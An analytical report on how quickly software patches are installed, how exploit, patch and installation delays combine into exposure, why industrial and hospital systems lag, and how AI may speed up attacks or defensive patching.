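A count of protected machines understates the remaining danger most when the most critical systems get the defence last. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems belong to hospitals and utilities, and a breach at one of those 50 does 20 times as much damage as a breach elsewhere. At 95% coverage, 51% of the possible damage remains if those 50 are the last to get the defence, but less than 3% remains if they are the first.

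Moore, Shannon and Brown concluded that Code Red mainly hit home users and small businesses, although early reports focused on large corporations. In early August about 21% of infected machines had names that indicated home broadband or dial-up connections, and only 0.5% had names typical of web servers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers left more than three-quarters of the machines unclassified. The daily pattern gives some further support. Infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, probably because many of the machines were office computers. Their users probably did not know they were running a web server, so they had no reason to patch it.

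Patching also varied widely between countries. By 14 August, owners had patched 60% of the tested machines in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea, 15% in Taiwan and 13% in China. The three Asian countries together had fewer than half as many machines infected on 19 July as the United States, but if those rates held for every infected machine, they had almost as many still unpatched. Moore, Shannon and Brown blamed poor communication with countries where English is not the main language. That can't be the whole explanation, since Germany reached 56% and Australia only 37%.

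Differences in money and staff are probably a more lasting cause of unequal protection. Lohn notes that large companies can pay skilled teams to watch for intrusions around the clock, while smaller organisations cannot afford large teams or the most talented people. In the United States, state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage much of the critical infrastructure, which has so many different systems that it is hard to defend them all well. Many utilities also run industrial equipment that is slow to patch.

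### Would AI make small targets worth attacking?

Poorly defended organisations may have escaped some attacks because attacking them wasn't worth the effort. Suppose breaking into a small clinic takes $2,000 of skilled work and brings in $500 on average. An attacker who wants money will leave the clinic alone, however weak its defences are. If an AI model can do the same work for $100, the clinic becomes worth attacking, and so does every other target that takes the same work and has an expected return between $100 and $2,000. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this argument about organisations that underinvest in security, some of which may have reasonably assumed that attackers would not bother with them. The same low coverage would then do much more harm than before.

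In *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), Moore, Paxson and their colleagues observed that attackers had paid little attention to software running on fewer than about 20,000 internet-connected machines, because a random probe would rarely find one. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. Faster searching had therefore made smaller groups of victims practical targets. This is a precedent for the mechanism, but it isn't evidence that AI has had the same effect.

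There are also reasons to expect a smaller change. Code Red hit home users and small firms in 2001 because trying another address took almost no effort, so being small gave little protection against automated attacks even then. Lohn's examples of cybercrime include holding schools and hospitals to ransom, so at least some of these targets were profitable without advanced AI. The argument is strongest for attacks that take skilled work on each victim and bring in too little to pay for it. Even for these attacks, AI may not reduce the cost of negotiating a ransom or laundering the money, so the total cost of an attack could fall by much less than the cost of the break-in.

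Some attackers do not seek profit. Lohn describes cyberterrorists as motivated by disruption or destruction and potentially well funded, but historically low in technical skill. Such a group might already want to attack a water utility, and a capable AI model might give it the skill it lacks. The danger to utilities could therefore increase even if attacking them never becomes profitable.

Large technology companies monitor systems and repair flaws for their clients, including small organisations, so a clinic that keeps its records with a well-run online service may get a fix as soon as a bank does. A clinic that runs its own old server probably won't. Coverage among clinics with their own servers would therefore be a better measure of how exposed clinics are than coverage across all machines that run the same software.

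## How fast patches are installed

The worked example's half-life of 100 days comes from a study of programs on Windows PCs between 2008 and 2012. Published figures range from about six days to more than six months, partly because systems differ and partly because researchers counted different things. In most of the data, installation slows over time. A patch can reach half of its machines in two weeks and still take more than a year to reach 95%.

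### Counting unpatched machines

To measure how fast a flaw is patched, researchers can probe a set of internet addresses soon after the flaw is announced, list the machines whose replies reveal it, and probe those machines again every day or week. The share still vulnerable at each date forms a *survival curve*, which equals 1 − C(t) for the listed machines if patching is the only defence. The day the curve falls to 50% is the *median time to patch*. It equals the half-life only when the remaining vulnerable machines are patched at a constant rate.

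A scan finds only machines that answer connections from outside, so it misses browsers, document readers and anything behind a firewall. It also misses machines that their owners patched before the first probe, which makes patching look slower than it was. An abandoned server can stay in the count for years. Its owner will probably never patch it, but an attacker can still use it.

Software makers can instead count the machines that fetch an update. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of 300 million Windows Update users, 80% of whom received a new patch within 24 hours. These counts leave out users who have turned off automatic updates, as is common in company networks.

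Website logs are another source, because browsers send their version number to the sites they visit. An earlier team used Google's server logs and concluded that 97% of active copies of Chrome had a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome patches typically took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable PCs. They attribute the gap mainly to copies that people had installed but rarely opened, which website logs don't record. Such copies can still be exploited, as the researchers showed in two demonstrations that used an old, forgotten copy of a program on a PC whose main copy was up to date.

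The study's data came from Symantec, whose security software recorded program files on 8.4 million PCs, 56% of them in the United States. This method covers programs that no network scan can find, but only for people who had installed Symantec's software and agreed to share data. The records also don't show when somebody deletes a program, so a PC may still be counted as vulnerable after the program is gone.

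PCs also drop out of such a study before anyone patches them, for example when the owner stops sharing data. Nappa and colleagues handled this with the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which multiplies together the shares that stay vulnerable in successive periods:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · …

Here n is the number of vulnerable machines still under observation at the start of a period, and d is the number that owners patch during it. Suppose 1,000 PCs are vulnerable. Owners patch 100 in the first week, 300 others then leave the study, and owners patch 60 of the remaining 600 in the second week. The estimated share still vulnerable is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting the 300 as unpatched would give 84%, and counting them as patched would give 54%. The estimator assumes that owners who leave the study patch at the same rate as those who stay. If owners tend to leave because they have abandoned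 the PC, the estimate makes patching look faster than it is.

### From six days to a hundred

In 2003 Eric Rescorla published a study of a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use for encryption. According to Nappa and colleagues, he modelled patching with a constant rate of 0.11 a day, which means a half-life of 6.3 days. But server owners patched in two bursts, one after the flaw became public and another after the release of Slapper, a worm that exploited it. Most of the patching in each burst happened within two weeks, and almost none after a month. If the modelled rate had applied to every server, fewer than 4% would have been vulnerable after a month, leaving little for a second burst to fix. The rate probably describes only the owners who responded to each event.

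Qualys, a company that scans its customers' systems for flaws, published longer half-lives, of 20 to 30 days, in a 2006 analysis of 30 million scans. Patches that vendors released on an irregular schedule spread more slowly, and some flaws did not become less common at all. Qualys' *Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* repeated the analysis with 104 million scans from 2008, which had found about 680 million vulnerabilities. The average half-life was still about 30 days and varied by industry, while the total lifespan of a flaw was "virtually unlimited". People who pay for regular scans probably patch faster than people who don't, so these half-lives are likely to be too short for systems in general.

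Public scans of web servers found slower progress. A mistake in the Debian version of OpenSSL, announced in 2008, had made servers generate unsafe encryption keys. Researchers scanned more than 50,000 servers every day, and 30% of the vulnerable ones were still vulnerable six months after the announcement. Many owners seem to have replaced the unsafe key only when its certificate expired.

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, affected 1.4 million servers. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners patched it faster than in the Debian case. Even so, Nappa and colleagues report that more than half of the affected servers were still vulnerable after three months. Any such percentage depends on when the first scan took place. A first scan two days after the announcement would miss the owners who patched on the first day, making owners as a whole look slower than they were.

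Nappa and colleagues studied 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs and sorted them into 408 groups that vendors had patched together. For 29% of the groups, the patch reached half of the vulnerable PCs within 30 days, and for 54% it did so within 100 days. Another 22% never reached half before observation ended. Lohn and Jackson took their 100-day figure from this result and warned that the data might include time spent writing the patch. This seems unlikely, because Nappa and colleagues started counting on the day a patched version first appeared on a PC.

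The 100-day figure is a midpoint between very different programs. The median time for a patch to reach half of the PCs was 15 days for Chrome, 79 for Microsoft Word, 188 for Adobe Reader and 247 for Adobe's Flash Player. For Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic that users had to update by hand, no patch reached half. The study also gives a median of 45 days across all users, but that figure appears to exclude the 22% of groups that never reached half. If so, a model that used 45 days instead of 100 would leave out the slowest patches.

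### An early burst and a long tail

Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome patches took 15 days to reach half of PCs, 246 days to reach 90% and 447 days to reach 95%. If the unpatched share had kept halving every 15 days, patches would have reached 90% after 50 days and 95% after 65. Instead, each halving took about 100 days as the unpatched share fell from 50% to 10%, and the halving from 10% to 5% took about 200. These are medians over many updates, so individual updates may not have followed this path exactly, but the slowdown is much too large to be an artefact of averaging.

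In the worked example, attackers get the capability on day 120. A constant half-life of 15 days would leave 0.4% of PCs unpatched by then. The measured medians imply that more than 10% were still unpatched, so a defender who extrapolated from the first two weeks would underestimate the number of exposed PCs by a factor of at least 25.

Two patches with similar half-lives can also take very different amounts of time to reach most of the remaining machines. Nappa and colleagues plot two Chrome updates that both reached half of the vulnerable PCs within a few days. One reached 90% after 52 days, and the other took four times as long.

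Only 28% of the patches in the study reached 95% of vulnerable PCs during the observation period. That understates the eventual share, since the data end in 2012 and the latest patches had little time to spread. The times for those that did reach 95% fall into two clusters, one within about 150 days and another after about 300. Considering only the successful patches can be misleading. Adobe Reader's patches took a median of 188 days to reach half of PCs and 219 to reach 90%. The small gap doesn't show that patching sped up, because the second median covers only the 13% of Reader's flaw groups that reached 90%.

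Differences between owners are enough to produce a long tail, as in the earlier example of two groups with different half-lives, because owners who patch quickly leave the vulnerable population first. Nappa and colleagues found some evidence of such differences. They identified 369 security analysts by the specialist tools on their PCs, and patches typically reached half of that group in 18 days, compared with 45 days for all users. Versions that updated silently reached half in 27 days, compared with 41 days for those that needed the user's help. A constant rate may therefore be a fair model for a group of similar machines, even where it doesn't fit the whole population.

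The rate can also rise again when attacks begin. In April 2011, attackers were already using a flaw in Flash Player when it became public. Patching began three days later, fast at first and then more slowly. A second wave started on 25 May, ten days after attacks began to surge, when 86% of the vulnerable PCs were still unpatched. That wave faded too, and the patch never reached half of the vulnerable PCs. Owners responded to Code Red and Slapper in the same way, so repeated bursts are probably normal when people manually patch well-known flaws.

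A half-life gives a useful estimate of patch coverage in the first weeks but a poor estimate of the time to reach 95%. Counting the machines still vulnerable after six months or a year gives better information about the slowest machines to be patched. Without such a count, a model with separate fast-patching and slow-patching groups is safer than a single curve, though it requires an estimate of the slow group's size.

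### Flaws that attackers already use

More recent figures mostly concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Verizon, a telecoms company, reports on how organisations deal with these flaws in its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. According to CyberScoop, a news site, the 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws that affected them, down from 38% in the 2025 edition, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) dates the newer data from November 2024 to October 2025, so they predate Claude Mythos Preview.

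Qualys supplied some of the data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records from the company's customers, which count each instance of a flaw separately. In the 2025 data, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Patching then slowed, leaving 9%, or about 47 million instances, open.

These numbers provide another test of the constant rate. Owners had already closed about 12% of instances before CISA listed the flaw. The open share then fell from 88% to 35% in 28 days, which implies a half-life of about 21 days. At that rate, only 5% would be open about 87 days after listing. But with a tail of 9% still open, coverage does not reach the 95% target in any useful period, even though the half-life is much shorter than in the worked example.

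Abbasi's 9% is the share of individual copies of a flaw left open, while Verizon's 26% is the share of cases in which an organisation fixed every copy. If each copy independently has a 91% chance of closure, an organisation with 14 copies has a 27% chance of closing them all. The same distinction probably explains why Abbasi gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure while Verizon gives 43. The organisation-level figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one way in, while the count of machines matters more for a worm.

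The slowdown in 2025 coincided with a much larger workload, with KEV-linked instances in the Qualys data rising from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in one year. Abbasi reports that customers closed more of them than ever and that the median stayed at 9 days. Verizon suggested that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on human decisions and approvals. Abbasi agrees and concludes that only automation can close the gap.

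The evidence for a fixed limit is weak. Abbasi's totals imply that the share of instances still open after 28 days fell from about 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, even though the workload more than quadrupled. One bad year after two good ones could reflect a limit or a backlog that organisations will clear. Some of the growth in workload may come from new customers or more scanned machines, which Abbasi does not separate from growth in the number of listed flaws. Qualys also sells the kind of automation that Abbasi recommends.

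Verizon uses remediation data from Tenable as well as from its competitor Qualys, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). This reduces the bias from any single vendor, but not the bias towards organisations that pay somebody to look for flaws. The figures also cover flaws that defenders have unusually strong reasons to fix. Both suggest that the typical flaw on the typical system stays open longer than these figures indicate.

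### Industrial systems

*Operational technology* (OT) is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, states that only 15% of organisations patch OT systems at least monthly.

The finding that 15% of organisations install patches at least monthly comes from a survey of 150 executives in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. TXOne Networks, which sells security equipment for industrial sites, ran the survey with the consultancy Frost & Sullivan for its *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report 2024* (2025). TXOne Networks' *OT Patch Management Playbook* (2024) gives the result as 85% of organisations not patching regularly. The playbook does not define "regularly", but it probably means at least monthly, because the two percentages add up to 100.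 SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* adds that a majority install patches quarterly or less often.

Even if TXOne's 150 respondents were a random sample, the 15% could be off by about 6 percentage points in either direction. Kaspersky, another security company, reports that 31.4% of industrial organisations patch monthly, 46.9% every few months and 12.4% once or twice a year. Chance in TXOne's sample alone can't explain the difference between 15% and 31.4%, so the two companies probably asked different questions or surveyed different kinds of firm. In both surveys, most organisations patch less than once a month.

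Patching frequency implies a minimum average delay, though not a half-life. If an operator installs all available patches every 90 days, a new patch waits 45 days on average. With one maintenance period a year, the average wait is six months. The delay is longer if the operator skips a patch. These averages assume that a patch exists, but many industrial systems run old platforms such as Windows XP, which Microsoft released more than 20 years ago.

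| System | Date of data | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (Chrome) | 2008–2012 | Days to reach 50%, 90% and 95% of vulnerable PCs | 15, 246 and 447 | Nappa and colleagues |
| Desktop program (Word) | 2008–2012 | Days to reach 50% and 90% of vulnerable PCs | 79 and 799 | Nappa and colleagues |
| Phone (Android kernel and drivers) | 2011 | Median time to patch | 30–40 weeks | Cited by Nappa and colleagues |
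| Web server (Debian key flaw) | 2008 | Still vulnerable after six months | 30% | Cited by Nappa and colleagues |
| Web server (Heartbleed) | 2014 | Still vulnerable after three months | Over 50% | Cited by Nappa and colleagues |
| Business systems, including network devices | 2025 | Instances of exploited flaws open 28 days after listing | 35% | Abbasi |
| Industrial control | 2024 | Organisations that patch at least monthly | 15% | IAPS, from TXOne's survey |

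The phone and browser figures are more than ten years old and may no longer hold. The 2025 figure does not separate network devices, such as routers and firewalls, from servers and laptops. Differences between rows are therefore only rough evidence about which systems are patched most slowly.

### Why owners wait

In TXOne's survey, the most common obstacle to patching was a lack of staff or expertise, which 48% of respondents named, followed by concern about disruption or downtime (47%) and a lack of vendor support or patch testing (43%). According to the playbook, the 85% who don't patch regularly all hold off because they worry about downtime, which can't be right if fewer than half of the respondents called downtime a main challenge. Hiring more technicians would help some of these organisations, but would do little for one that is waiting for its vendor.

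Owners also delay installing patches while they test them. No organisation in TXOne's survey skipped testing entirely, and 57% had a dedicated test environment. The playbook cites the faulty CrowdStrike update, which affected nearly eight million Windows devices, as a reason for rigorous testing. Dumitraș (2015), one of Nappa's co-authors, writes that any update system has two conflicting aims, to shorten exposure to attack and to avoid breaking other software that depends on the patched program.

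Nearly 60% of the organisations in the survey install patches during planned downtime or maintenance periods. IAPS adds that daily operations at hospitals and public utilities often leave no time to take systems offline.

Some delays lie outside the owner's control. In the survey, 41% of organisations wait until the equipment's vendor supports a patch. For unsupported products, that support never comes. Android phones faced similar delays in 2011, because each phone's manufacturer had to deliver the fix to its own customers.

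Owners also can't patch software that they don't know they have. About half of the Symantec users with the Flash browser plug-in also had Adobe Air, a separate program that contained its own copy of Flash. Updating the plug-in didn't update the copy in Air. Some printer drivers installed a version of Adobe Reader for reading the manual. A patched PC could become vulnerable again if its owner later installed a product that included an old copy of the same software, so the model in which coverage only rises is slightly too optimistic. Nappa and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical Windows user had to keep up with 14 separate update mechanisms. An accurate inventory would help most in organisations with many such copies, because a central team could then find them without relying on each user.

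Even well-run organisations have to choose which patches to install first. Some Qualys customers identify flaws that attackers are likely to use and fix them before CISA lists them. In 2025 they closed 63.7 million instances of these flaws before listing, 30% more than in 2024. The total number of instances grew faster, so the share closed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Better prioritisation probably still protected the most important systems sooner.

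Patching records can understate how many machines are protected, because they leave out other defences. In TXOne's survey, 46% of organisations use measures such as network segmentation when they can't patch. Some also use *virtual patching*, in which a device in front of the machine blocks known exploits. TXOne sells such devices, so it has an interest in recommending them. Just over half of the organisations rely on extra monitoring when no patch is available. Monitoring may help them respond to a break-in, but it doesn't by itself stop attackers from exploiting the flaw.

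## Which delay matters most after a flaw is disclosed

The number of systems attackers can reach after a flaw becomes public depends on how long developers take to write a patch, if one doesn't already exist, how long users take to install it, and how long attackers take to write an exploit. Lohn and Jackson fitted a curve to records of each delay and combined the three to see where better technology would help most. Their exploit curve is now badly out of date, but their conclusion that faster installation would help much more than faster patch writing mostly holds.

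### The three curves

All times run from the day the flaw becomes public. About 78% of flaws already have a patch by then. For the other 22%, the share with a patch by day t is

D(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

This is a *Weibull curve*. Its scale, 18.2 days, is the time by which developers have finished 63% of the patches. Its shape, 0.57, is below 1, which means that a patch becomes less likely to arrive on any given day the longer the flaw has waited. Developers therefore tend to fix a flaw soon or leave it for a long time. According to this curve, 44% of the missing patches arrive in the first week and 86% within two months, but the slow ones raise the mean wait to about 29 days.

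Once a patch exists, the share of systems that have installed it t days later is

1 − e^(−t/144)

This is the curve from the worked example, with a half-life of 100 days and a mean wait of 144.

The third curve gives the share of flaws for which somebody has written an exploit:

E(t) = 0.135 · t^0.349 · e^(−0.00079t)

After one day, 13.5% of flaws have an exploit. The power of t slows the share's growth over time, so that each doubling of the time raises it by about a quarter. The last factor slows growth further because some flaws never get an exploit. The share reaches half at about day 50 and peaks at 80% around day 442. After that the formula gives a falling share, which would mean existing exploits were disappearing, so it isn't reliable beyond about 14 months.

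Lohn and Jackson took this curve from a study of ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits, and checked it against the records of a private exploit developer. The two agree closely, but the comparison tests only the curve's shape, not its height. The developer had written exploits for 160 flaws, and Lohn and Jackson had to estimate how many others it had passed over. They chose the number that gave the best fit, about 80.

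They left out the time attackers need to distribute an exploit, because that can already be very short.

### How the curves combine

A system stays unpatched through two delays in a row. If developers take 20 days to write a patch and the owner takes another 60 to install it, the system is open for 80 days. Both delays are random, so the share of systems patched by day t has to include every way of dividing t between them. For each possible release day τ, the model multiplies the chance that the patch came out that day by the chance that an owner installed it in the remaining t − τ days, and then adds up the products:

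P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ d(τ) · (1 − e^(−(t−τ)/144)) dτ

Here d(τ) is the density of patch releases on day τ, which is the slope of D. The operation is called a *convolution*. Lohn and Jackson's printed equation mistakenly uses D in place of d. D counts all patches released so far, so a patch from day 5 would be counted again on every later day. On day 55 the printed formula gives a value of about 5, but a share cannot exceed 1. Their published results match the correct formula, so the error seems to be only in the printed equation.

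Attackers can break into a system if it is unpatched and an exploit exists. The exposed share is therefore

(1 − P(t)) · E(t)

The share of systems still unpatched on day 55 can be estimated by hand. By then, 15.3% of the flaws still have no patch, so every system with one of those flaws is open. The other 84.7% got a patch after about 12 days on average, so owners have had about 43 days to install it. At the model's rate, e^(−43/144), or about 74%, have not installed it. The unpatched share is 15.3% plus 74% of 84.7%, or about 78%. The full integral gives 78.5%.

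For the exploit curve, 55^0.349 is about 4.05. Multiplying by 0.135 gives 0.547, and multiplying by the last factor, 0.957, gives 0.523. The exposed share is 0.785 × 0.523, or 41%, the highest value the model reaches. After a year, 10.7% of systems are unpatched and 79% of flaws have an exploit, so 8.5% are exposed.

The 41% is an average over many flaws. For about half of them, attackers have an exploit that works on 78.5% of systems, and for the rest they have none. The figure covers only the 22% of flaws that became public before a patch existed. If exploits appear equally fast for the other flaws, their average peaks at 36% on about day 45.

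Multiplying the two shares is valid only if patching and exploitation are independent. Lohn and Jackson say they may not be, since flaws that are quick to exploit may also be quick to patch, which would make the true exposed share lower than 41%. The share could also be higher, because attackers can study a released patch to find the flaw and then finish the exploit before most owners install the fix.

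### Speeding up one stage at a time

The table applies the published parameters to the flaws that have no patch at first.

| Change to the model | Highest share exposed | Share exposed on day 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41% | 37% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 36% | 31% |
| Owners install patches five times as fast | 28% | 9.5% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 100% | 60% |
| Instant exploits and instant patches | 100% | 50% |
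| Instant exploits, installation five times as fast | 100% | 15% |
| Instant exploits, instant patches, installation five times as fast | 100% | 3% |

Writing patches instantly lowers the peak by about 13%, and installing them five times as fast lowers it by about 31%. In their report for policymakers, Lohn and Jackson give the second figure as about 25%, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. They also write that faster installation would decrease the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent", but the number can't fall by more than 100%. The exposed share falls from 37% to 9.5%, so they probably meant that exposure would be about a quarter as high.

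After a flaw is disclosed, a system waits an average of 29 days for developers to write the patch and another 144 for the owner to install it. Writing patches instantly would therefore save 29 days, while installing them five times faster would save 115.

Instant patch writing also does nothing for the 78% of flaws that already have a patch when they become public. Across all flaws, it would reduce exposure on day 100 only from 32.5% to 31.1% in this model, so it would hardly change how many machines attackers can reach.

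Cosandal and colleagues give a more general reason to work on the slower step. In their model, defenders divide a fixed budget between discovering flaws and patching them. The expected number of exploits is lowest when both steps run at the same effective rate, after allowing for the patching capacity that newly arriving flaws use up. This result assumes that a unit of effort speeds up either step by the same amount. Installing patches on a million machines may well be harder to speed up than writing one patch, so working on the slower step isn't always the better choice.

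The best place to invest also changes as defenders improve. If owners installed patches five times as fast, the mean wait for installation would drop to 29 days, about the same as the wait for the patch. If exploits were instant, instant patch writing would then cut the share of systems exposed on day 100 from 15% to 3%. Lohn and Jackson's low estimate of the value of automatic patch writing therefore depends on installation staying slow.

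### Why equal progress helps attackers

If AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, exposure on day 100 would still rise by about a third, from 37% to 50%. (Lohn and Jackson round the increase to 30%.) If only exploits were instant, it would rise by 60%.

In this model, attackers only have to write the exploit. Defenders have to write the patch and then get it installed, and writing it takes only 29 of their 173 days. When AI removes both writing delays, attackers can attack immediately, while defenders still need 144 days on average to get the patch installed.

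Lohn and Jackson add that a patch has to meet a higher standard than an exploit, because administrators need to know that it won't break anything else. Lohn notes that attackers can tolerate more failures, though a failed attack may reveal their intentions or methods. A model whose code works nine times out of ten might therefore already be useful to attackers, while administrators would still want to test everything it wrote.

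The disadvantage arises only if installation doesn't speed up along with the other two stages. If AI made all three stages twice as fast, the exposed share would still peak at 41%, but it would do so on about day 28 instead of day 55 and then fall twice as fast, so defenders would be better off than before. If only the two writing delays disappear, the disadvantage lasts until about day 260. After that, the exposed share is slightly lower than in the original model, because patches reached some systems earlier and most flaws would have had an exploit by then anyway. Much of the harm would already have happened, though.

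Equal progress can also hurt defenders in other models. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) cites work in which breach rates rise when both sides adopt AI, because the race between exploit and patch speeds up. In Cosandal and colleagues' example of equal doubling, the discovery of flaws falls behind, while patching is fast enough. Their model therefore implies speeding up a different step from Lohn and Jackson's model, which starts when a flaw becomes public and so cannot show a bottleneck in discovery.

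### The curves in 2026

Lohn and Jackson's exploit curve, which gives 26% after seven days, was already too slow for important flaws in 2023. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a report from that year by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. The agencies found that after certain critical patches, an exploit was usually widely available on criminal forums in less than a week. Their figure covers only flaws that criminals found worth the effort, so it would be wrong to apply it to every flaw.

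Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures how long after a patch's release attackers begin to exploit the flaw. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. The mean would also be −7 if attackers exploited half of the flaws 30 days before the patch and half 16 days after it, so it does not show that attackers were ahead on every flaw. Mandiant's series also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, while Lohn and Jackson's curve covers exploits that somebody wrote, whether or not anyone used them in an attack.

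AI probably had little to do with the change up to 2025. Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, writes that the company does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. There are signs that AI's role has grown since then. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against the print-management program PaperCut, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write and run exploits. The first break-in took less than four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can turn released patches into exploits, because of the concern that they could make this faster and less dependent on expertise.

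If every flaw had an exploit after one day, the model's share of exposed systems would be nearly 100% instead of 13% on day 1, 78% instead of 41% on day 55, and 10.7% instead of 8.5% after a year. Faster exploits therefore do most of their damage in the first few months. Exploits that took an hour, or no time at all, would change these results little, because fewer than 1% of systems install a patch on any given day at the model's rate. But when software updates itself and most machines get the patch within 24 hours, as happened for some Windows Update users, an exploit that takes an hour is much more dangerous than one that takes a day.

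Installing patches faster doesn't help a victim who is attacked before the patch exists. Finding the flaw before attackers do would help, and a temporary workaround might too. Writing the patch faster would also protect systems sooner, but only slightly when installation is slow. In the original model, 98% of systems are still unpatched ten days after such a flaw becomes public, and 93% would be even if the patch had been ready on the first day.

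The installation curve is too slow for flaws that attackers are known to use, at least in organisations that pay for scanning. In Abbasi's data, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. At Lohn and Jackson's rate, 82% would be open 28 days after a patch came out. But every flaw in Abbasi's data already has an exploit, so all the open instances are exposed, and 35% is close to the 38% that the complete model gives for day 28. Abbasi's long tail of 9% is also close to the model's 8.5% after a year. This agreement is probably mostly luck, because the owners in his data patched faster than the model assumes and attackers had exploits sooner, and the two errors roughly cancel. The match is therefore not good evidence that the curves are still right.

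The same installation curve is much too fast for some equipment. *Operation Patchlight*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, states that hospital equipment takes 491 days on average to get critical security updates. If a patch were available at once and the remaining unpatched equipment were updated at a constant rate, 82% would be unpatched on day 100 and 48% after a year, compared with 50% and 8% in the model. A hospital that used the average curve to plan its defences would greatly underestimate how long its equipment would stay vulnerable.

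The time needed to write patches is harder to judge. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes AI as beginning to automate both the discovery of flaws and the writing of fixes. Faster discovery could slow patch writing down. IAPS warns that it is already putting pressure on developers and will leave the organisations that install patches with growing backlogs. Patch writing would have to take about five times as long as in Lohn and Jackson's data before it delayed protection as much as installation does. Such a slowdown seems unlikely for large vendors, but it is possible for a small volunteer project that suddenly receives hundreds of reports.

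### Could AI that tests patches speed up installation?

Many owners delay a patch because they fear it will break something, so better testing is an obvious use for AI. Lohn and Jackson suggested in 2022 that ways of verifying a patch's reliability could give defenders the confidence to update sooner. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Not All Mitigations Are Created Equal* proposes using AI to create patches and virtual environments to test them, but adds that people will still have other reasons not to install an available patch.

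How much AI could help by speeding up testing depends on how much of the wait testing causes. Nobody seems to have measured this for the systems in Lohn and Jackson's data. If testing takes up a third of the mean wait of 144 days and AI eliminates that time completely, the mean falls to 96 days. With instant exploits and a patch available at once, exposure on day 100 drops from 50% to 35%. This is a substantial gain, but installation is only 1.5 times as fast. Making it five times as fast would require removing 80% of the wait. Faster testing alone could achieve that only if testing caused at least 80% of the wait, which is hard to reconcile with TXOne's finding that staff shortages and downtime are the most common obstacles at industrial sites.

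AI could also reduce some of the other delays. Lohn distinguishes organisations that have too few people to work through a long list of patches from those that don't know how a patch will affect the rest of their network. Reliable AI agents that can work independently might be enough for the first group. The second group may need AI with expert-level judgement, since the effects of a patch can depend on how an organisation has connected its systems. He also expects limited gains from using AI to improve patches, because large companies with teams of experts already write many of them.

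Some delays would remain even if every patch were perfect. If users tolerate only one restart a day, or a service contract limits downtime, the owner has to wait to install a patch however quickly the tests finish. Lohn suggests that *live patching*, which changes a program while it is running, may be necessary before defenders can benefit fully from AI's speed. Approval can also be slow. Managers could delegate decisions or approve future versions of a product in advance, but Lohn notes that cutting these procedures creates technical and legal risks that organisations may not accept.

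Faster installation also increases the damage from a bad patch. Suppose the vendor discovers a fault in an update one day after release and withdraws it. By then, about 0.7% of machines would have installed it at the model's original rate, compared with about 3.4% at five times that rate. To keep the number of broken machines the same, AI testing would have to catch about four-fifths of the faults that current testing misses.

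## How AI offensive capability reaches many actors

The patching curves start on the day a flaw becomes public. Attackers who rely on AI must also wait for a good enough model. In tests published in 2026, this wait, the diffusion lag L, was mostly four to seven months for open-weight models. Those tests usually cover parts of an attack, and the lag appears to be longer for building a working exploit than for reproducing a known flaw.

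### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing power, and chips keep improving. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of these trends. More developers can reach a given level of performance, and the developers with the most computing power can reach a higher level than before. The leader can therefore stay ahead while a dangerous level of capability spreads to other developers. A hospital with an unpatched server is in danger once attackers have the capability to exploit it, even if the best models are far more capable.

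Bernardi and colleagues give an early example of falling costs. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If the fall was steady, the cost halved about every seven months. At that rate, a developer with a quarter of the leader's budget has to wait about 14 months to afford the same performance, and one with a hundredth has to wait four years.

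Some recent followers have been much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150.0, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Moonshot seems to have used about one-eleventh as much computing power as OpenAI, although the figure for GPT-5 is marked as speculative.

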